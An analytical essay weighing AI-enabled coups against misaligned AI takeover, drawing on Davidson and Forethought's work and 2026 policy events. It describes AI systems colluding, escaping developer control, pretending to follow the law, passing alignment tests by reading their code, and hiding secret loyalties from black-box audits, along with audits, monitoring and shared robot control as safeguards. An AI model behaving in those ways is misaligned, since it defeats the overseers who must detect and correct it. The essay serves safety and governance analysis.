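The first reply moves the danger from the company to the president. Hashim was already objecting in *Government control of AI has begun* that the White House was making up its own rules about who could use dangerous AI. The government also may not find out in time. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes the commentator Dave Kasten as saying that people inside Anthropic had Mythos about a month before the government knew of it. A month is probably too short for a coup at the pace of early 2026, but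 it would be much more useful to a plotter if AI research were moving nine times as fast.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the first Mythos post thought the most exposed countries would be those with weak civilian control of the military and no government relationship with the leading AI companies. If so, Mythos should raise the chance of a coup somewhere in the world more than it raises the chance of one in the United States, which Davidson puts at 10%. The hacking route that Davidson and his co-authors describe depends on armies having many autonomous weapons. Until they do, hacking tools can cause confusion during a coup but can't replace the soldiers needed to carry it out.

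A misaligned AI could also use better hacking to escape its developer's control, so the model's abilities raise both risks. Only the restrictions on who can use the model clearly favour a coup. Those restrictions may not matter for long, because similar abilities should reach rival developers quickly and open models eventually, according to the first Mythos post. Anthropic would then lose its exclusive access, but more small groups could use similar tools to disrupt a government.

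## How control over AI developers shifts the comparison

Rival developers with equally good AI make a coup harder, but they may do little to prevent a misaligned takeover. Davidson told Cognitive Revolution that he can easily believe one person would try to seize power, but finds it less likely that the leaders of many AI companies would all want to do so and work together. Misalignment is more likely to be shared across companies because they train their AI in similar ways, and Davidson could imagine ten misaligned systems colluding.

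### Three developers instead of one

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose several companies are equally capable, and seizing power requires all of them to take part. Each leader has a 30% chance of being willing to join a coup, whatever the others do. Any particular company's AI also has a 30% chance of being misaligned, but if it is, each of the others has an 80% chance of being misaligned too.

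With three companies, the chance that every leader is willing is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance that every AI is misaligned is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 19%.

| Companies | All leaders willing | All AIs misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 24% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 19% |

With three companies instead of one, coup plotters are about eleven times less likely to find the partners they need, but the chance that all the companies' AIs are misaligned falls by only about a third.

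But the result reverses if one company is enough for a takeover. The chance that at least one of three leaders is willing to attempt a coup is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The chance that at least one of the three AIs is misaligned is about 37%, because misalignment tends to affect all of them or none. Adding companies then raises the risk of a coup more than the risk of a misaligned takeover.

The number of companies matters less than whether they can stop each other. If one is far ahead, the others can do little to stop it. Davidson thinks a secret loyalty would be much harder to pull off if the companies were evenly matched, because people would wonder why one company's systems had ended up running so much of the military, and rivals would know enough to look for the loyalty.

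He thinks two companies could provide much of this protection. On AXRP, he suggested they could build their systems separately, audit each other's for secret loyalties, and share control of military robots. For example, OpenAI's system might operate a robot that Anthropic's could shut down. In the table's row for two companies, both halves of the robot fail together 9% of the time for a coup and 24% for misalignment. The separation also has to extend to equipment design. Davidson and colleagues point out that several military contractors could share a single weakness if they all used one developer's AI for that work.

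A president has less to fear from competition. Davidson said that when a government hands control to AI, it doesn't matter if there are a hundred AI companies, because the government will use only some of them and can insist on the loyalties it wants. Competition might even help the president, because if one company refuses to sell him AI without safeguards, he can ask another.

There may not be many companies for long, either. Davidson expects trillion-dollar development projects, and when he spoke in 2025 the world was making less than a trillion dollars' worth of computer chips a year. At that rate, there would be enough chips for only one such project, or two at half the size. But Filan pointed out that employees take knowledge with them when they move between companies. That might keep the companies closer in capability, though it would matter less once AI did most of the research.

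### A single national project

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI efforts into one national project. The usual safety argument is that competing companies neglect safety to stay ahead, and a single project would have no domestic rival to beat.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar accept that merging would reduce this kind of racing, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other. Governments could also restrain competing companies without merging them, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies check each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

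The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling America's chips could give it a bigger lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or by trying harder to steal the American models. And if politicians had promoted the project as a way to beat China, they might find it awkward to pause at that stage. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, and they doubt it would reduce that risk significantly.

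They are more confident that merging would concentrate power. Nobody outside the project would have the same expertise, so outsiders would struggle to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have no competitor pushing it to sell its best AI to the public, and it would probably work more closely with the government, partly because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects. Davidson and colleagues add that the project couldn't rely on its own AI to check its systems for secret loyalties, because that AI might have the same loyalty.

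Suppose, using invented numbers, that merging three companies into one reduces racing enough to cut each AI's chance of being misaligned from 30% to 20%. The chance that every important AI is misaligned barely changes, from 19% to 20%, because losing the other two systems, which might have turned out fine, offsets the benefit of less racing. The chance that every leader who matters is willing to stage a coup rises from 2.7% to 30%. Merging looks much better if any one misaligned system could take over by itself, because the chance of having at least one falls from 37% to 20%. If one company was also already enough for a coup, the chance of finding a willing leader falls from 66% to 30%, so merging reduces both risks.

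Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that merging would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. On AXRP, Davidson said that a national project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the status quo. These views are compatible because he thought that, under the status quo, very little constrained the companies and nothing explicit would stop a president from demanding AI without safeguards. He thought several regulated projects would be better still.

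A carefully designed national project might require the legislature to approve its top appointments, and might license several private companies to adapt its models and sell access to them. Courts, legislators and perhaps allied countries would supervise it. But according to Forethought, these checks would all depend on policy. The project could drop them once it was powerful enough to ignore objections, whereas a company with competitors has to offer good products to survive.

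### A project shared between countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a way to get the benefits of a monopoly without giving one country control. Nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, would ban large training runs outside the project. Without competitors, they could slow down when AI began to improve itself, and even a pause of a few months could be very useful. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted models and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

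The note's case against dictatorship is partly statistical. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a coalition that follows its median member is safer than a country that follows one randomly chosen leader. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.09%.

But the proposal doesn't give the median leader control. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI and what principles it follows, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Protection against an American president therefore depends on which decisions count as major, and on whether he would respect a vote he had lost when half of the computing power was on American soil.

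The proposal also appears as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, with a table that compares it with regulated private companies. The table lists less racing and more time to deal with misalignment as advantages of the international project, and abuse of power as a disadvantage. It also lists bureaucratic incompetence as a possible cause of AI takeover, so the project might not use the extra time well. The newsletter version tentatively favours the project, but with less enthusiasm than before, because its author now thinks AI progress might be less explosive and ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly but don't reduce the danger of concentrated power.

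### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Davidson thinks coups are in one respect easier to prevent than misalignment, because the technical problems are less hard. Nearly everyone would lose from a coup, so people who already have some power could keep each other in check. But the people most likely to attempt one run the organisations that would have to adopt the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Effect on a coup | Effect on a misaligned takeover | Who could remove it |
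|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Could expose a plot before anyone relies on the AI | Could expose unintended goals | Company leaders |
| No unrestricted internal access | Denies a plotter advice and labour | Monitoring could catch AI misbehaving | Company leaders |
| Sharing capabilities with overseers | Lets others keep up with the plotter | Allows better testing, but spreads dangerous tools | Company leaders, unless a law requires sharing |
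| Law-following military AI | Stops robots obeying a plotter | Little, if the AI only appears to obey | A president, if Congress and the military let him |

Audits help against both risks, but auditors need more than access to a finished model. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team that could only question a model missed its hidden objective, while teams with access to its training data found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who can only question a model can also miss simple secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, the code and the record of every change to it. If a company won't share these with outsiders, its own staff could do the deeper audit, but they might have to expose the person they work for.

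Dividing up the work at AI companies would make a plot harder. Davidson told AXRP that the people who shape an AI's personality could teach it to pass the alignment team's tests if they could read the code for those tests, so companies should keep the two groups separate. A second person could also review every change to the training code, which would force a plotter to find an accomplice.

Davidson suggests that each company deposit a copy of its model somewhere secure, so that later tests could expose a secret loyalty. Investigators would confirm that the copy is genuine by computing its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. Chips could regularly check that the model in use still has the same fingerprint. This would catch an executive who swapped in a disloyal version after the tests. It wouldn't catch a model that was misaligned from the start, since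 its fingerprint would never change, though later tests on the stored copy might still reveal the problem. The threat of later discovery is also less likely to deter a misaligned AI that expects to be in control within five years than an executive who could be in prison by then.

### Models that do anything

AI companies keep some "helpful-only" models, which carry out any request. Davidson thinks nobody should have access to one. He would instead give staff who need a dangerous ability for their work that ability alone, and have a separate program always watch for harmful activity. A researcher testing defences against hacking could then use AI to hack but not to learn how to take over the government.

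Part of the aim is to stop people from getting the idea of a coup. Davidson doubts that anyone is planning an AI-enabled coup today. He expects leaders to remove obstacles to whatever they want to do this month. A chief executive might never consider a coup until a brilliant, unscrupulous adviser pointed out that it was the best way to get what he wanted and explained how he could deny it afterwards.

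This safeguard is less effective against a misaligned AI, which can plan without being asked. Records of its actions could still expose it, but reviewing them afterwards works best when wrongdoing takes many steps. Davidson and colleagues warn that in the military, a single bad response might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The rule would be awkward to keep because researchers constantly retrain models for ordinary purposes, and retraining can remove refusals, sometimes by accident. Evaluators also need models that don't refuse, for example to measure how well an AI can design weapons. Davidson and colleagues suggest making such versions for particular tests and perhaps deleting them afterwards.

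A chief executive could abolish the rule and say it slows research. Davidson accepts this, but thinks a safeguard that imposes little burden is likely to survive because nobody has a good excuse to remove it. It is reasonable to hope that such a safeguard would stop opportunists, but it would offer much less protection against someone who has already decided to seize power. Its value therefore depends on how many would-be plotters are of each kind, which nobody knows.

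### Overseers with good enough AI

Human evaluators can't keep up with a company that has millions of AI workers doing its research. Davidson therefore wants companies to give evaluators access to their best research AI, and to let government security teams use their best hacking AI for defence. Davidson and colleagues think AI help with political strategy should usually be available to everyone, but AI help with weapons design should be available only to a few people, overseen by several government bodies.

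Access is most dangerous when only one person has it. If nobody has access, there is no plotter for the AI to help, as long as the safeguards hold. Giving access to thousands of people may include a terrorist or a foreign spy. Sharing access therefore reduces the risk of a coup but increases the risk of other kinds of misuse, which is the dilemma behind the restricted release of Claude Mythos.

It also matters who in the government gets access. Davidson said it's probably good for a head of state not to know everything an AI company is doing, because knowing would give him too much power. He would rather spread the information across different parts of government, and his report with Finnveden and Hadshar includes legislators from all the major parties among the recipients. A law that made companies share their best AI only with the White House would protect the country from a company's chief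 executive, but it would give the president the same advantage.

Docker pointed out that a chief executive could get around any sharing scheme by giving evaluators every model except the one powerful enough to help with a coup. Outsiders would need some way to notice, such as records of what the company's computers were doing, or employees willing to talk. Those records would also help against a misaligned AI.

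### Robots that obey the law

Military AI that follows the law is the main defence against a coup by a president. Davidson and colleagues also want no single person to command enough robots for one. The president could stay at the top of the chain of command, but his orders would go through several officers, each in charge of different robots. Some orders might need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

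Most of these safeguards wouldn't stop a misaligned AI that was pretending to obey the law. Splitting control among officers restrains the people giving orders, but the danger in an AI takeover is that the robots stop following orders. Buying from several developers helps more, to the extent that their AIs don't all fail together.

Filan worried that AI could follow the law too strictly. The United States exists because people broke British law, and it may sometimes be healthy for part of a country to break away illegally. The law can also be unclear. Filan joked that he was only 90% sure the Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but not an air force. If California tried to leave the union, an automated military would have to support one side.

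Davidson found this persuasive. He suggested that in unclear cases the AI could predict what the Supreme Court would decide if its judges were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, a few corrupt judges could authorise a coup and the robots would help. But somebody has to define good faith, and a president who controlled the definition could get the robots' help without rewriting anything else.

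A president could most easily block this safeguard before it was in place. Companies could put limits in their contracts that the government couldn't change on its own, but the government could refuse to sign. Davidson also thinks it isn't really legitimate for private companies to constrain an elected government. He would rather have Congress, the courts and the armed forces agree on the rules early, so that asking for a personally loyal army would be so obviously unacceptable that no president would try.

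### Protection by loyal friends

The danger of a coup can also give a president an excuse to put his allies in charge of AI companies. Although this would make it harder for the companies to plot against him, he could more easily use their AI against everyone else.

Most of the safeguards above need overseers, so nobody can avoid this problem by refusing to appoint any. A useful test is whether a measure adds people who can say no to the person proposing it. An auditor passes if the legislature appoints them and the president can't dismiss them. A presidential adviser with the power to switch off any company's AI fails, even if the adviser is good at catching disloyal executives.

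Filan asked whether an employee might secretly train an AI to refuse to help with coups. Davidson supports whistleblowing, but he was nervous about this because it is so close to planting a secret loyalty. If an employee can do it unnoticed, someone else at the company could train in harmful values the same way. He also thinks talk of coups can sound like an accusation, and prefers to ask for "system integrity", meaning proof that nobody has tampered with an AI. A company that wants to sell to the military has a commercial reason to offer that proof, even if its leaders find the idea of a coup absurd.

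### Who is bound in late 2026

AI companies faced more rules by October 2026 than when Davidson gave his 10% estimates. In January 2026, Anthropic published principles for Claude that instruct it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This instruction applies to company leaders as well as customers, and is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommended. But Anthropic can rewrite the principles, and they don't fully cover some of its specialised models.

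In September 2026 Amodei proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could help against both risks if they can watch how a company uses its best AI before release, when a secret loyalty or a hidden goal would be easiest to spread. However, a company could still remove the evaluators if its promise were the only thing keeping them there.

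Later that month, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. An auditor with enough access could make a secret loyalty harder to hide, and a board committee could question a chief executive. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also said that he would name the person to oversee it, so the accord lets a president see more of what the companies do without making the president's own actions more visible.

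California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, is firmer because the state can fine companies that break it. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control but doesn't mention a developer using a fully controlled model to seize power. An employee who discovered such a plot might still get some protection, but the law is written more for misaligned AI than for coups. A state law about developers also does very little to limit what a president can order the armed forces to do.

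A dispute over military use showed how weak a company's position can be. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The dispute was about particular uses, not a coup, and OpenAI said its agreement had limits too. Still, the dispute fits Davidson's warning that a few competing companies would have little bargaining power against a president who wanted AI without safeguards. Competition makes a coup by a company harder, but it also lets the government switch to another company when one refuses.

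The measures of 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly restrain company leaders. Limits on a president still come mainly from Congress, the courts and soldiers who might refuse an order. A president also has a say in how quickly machines replace those soldiers.

As another invented example, suppose a coup and a misaligned takeover each start at 10%, with company leaders accounting for 6 percentage points of the coup risk and a president for 4. New rules for companies remove two thirds of the risk from company leaders and one third of the takeover risk. The chance of a coup falls to 6%, two thirds of which now comes from the president, and the chance of a takeover falls to about 7%. But if the rules also let the president choose who supervises the companies, and this raises the risk from the president from 4 points to 6, the chance of a coup is 8%. Both risks are then lower than at the start, but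 a coup is more likely than a takeover.
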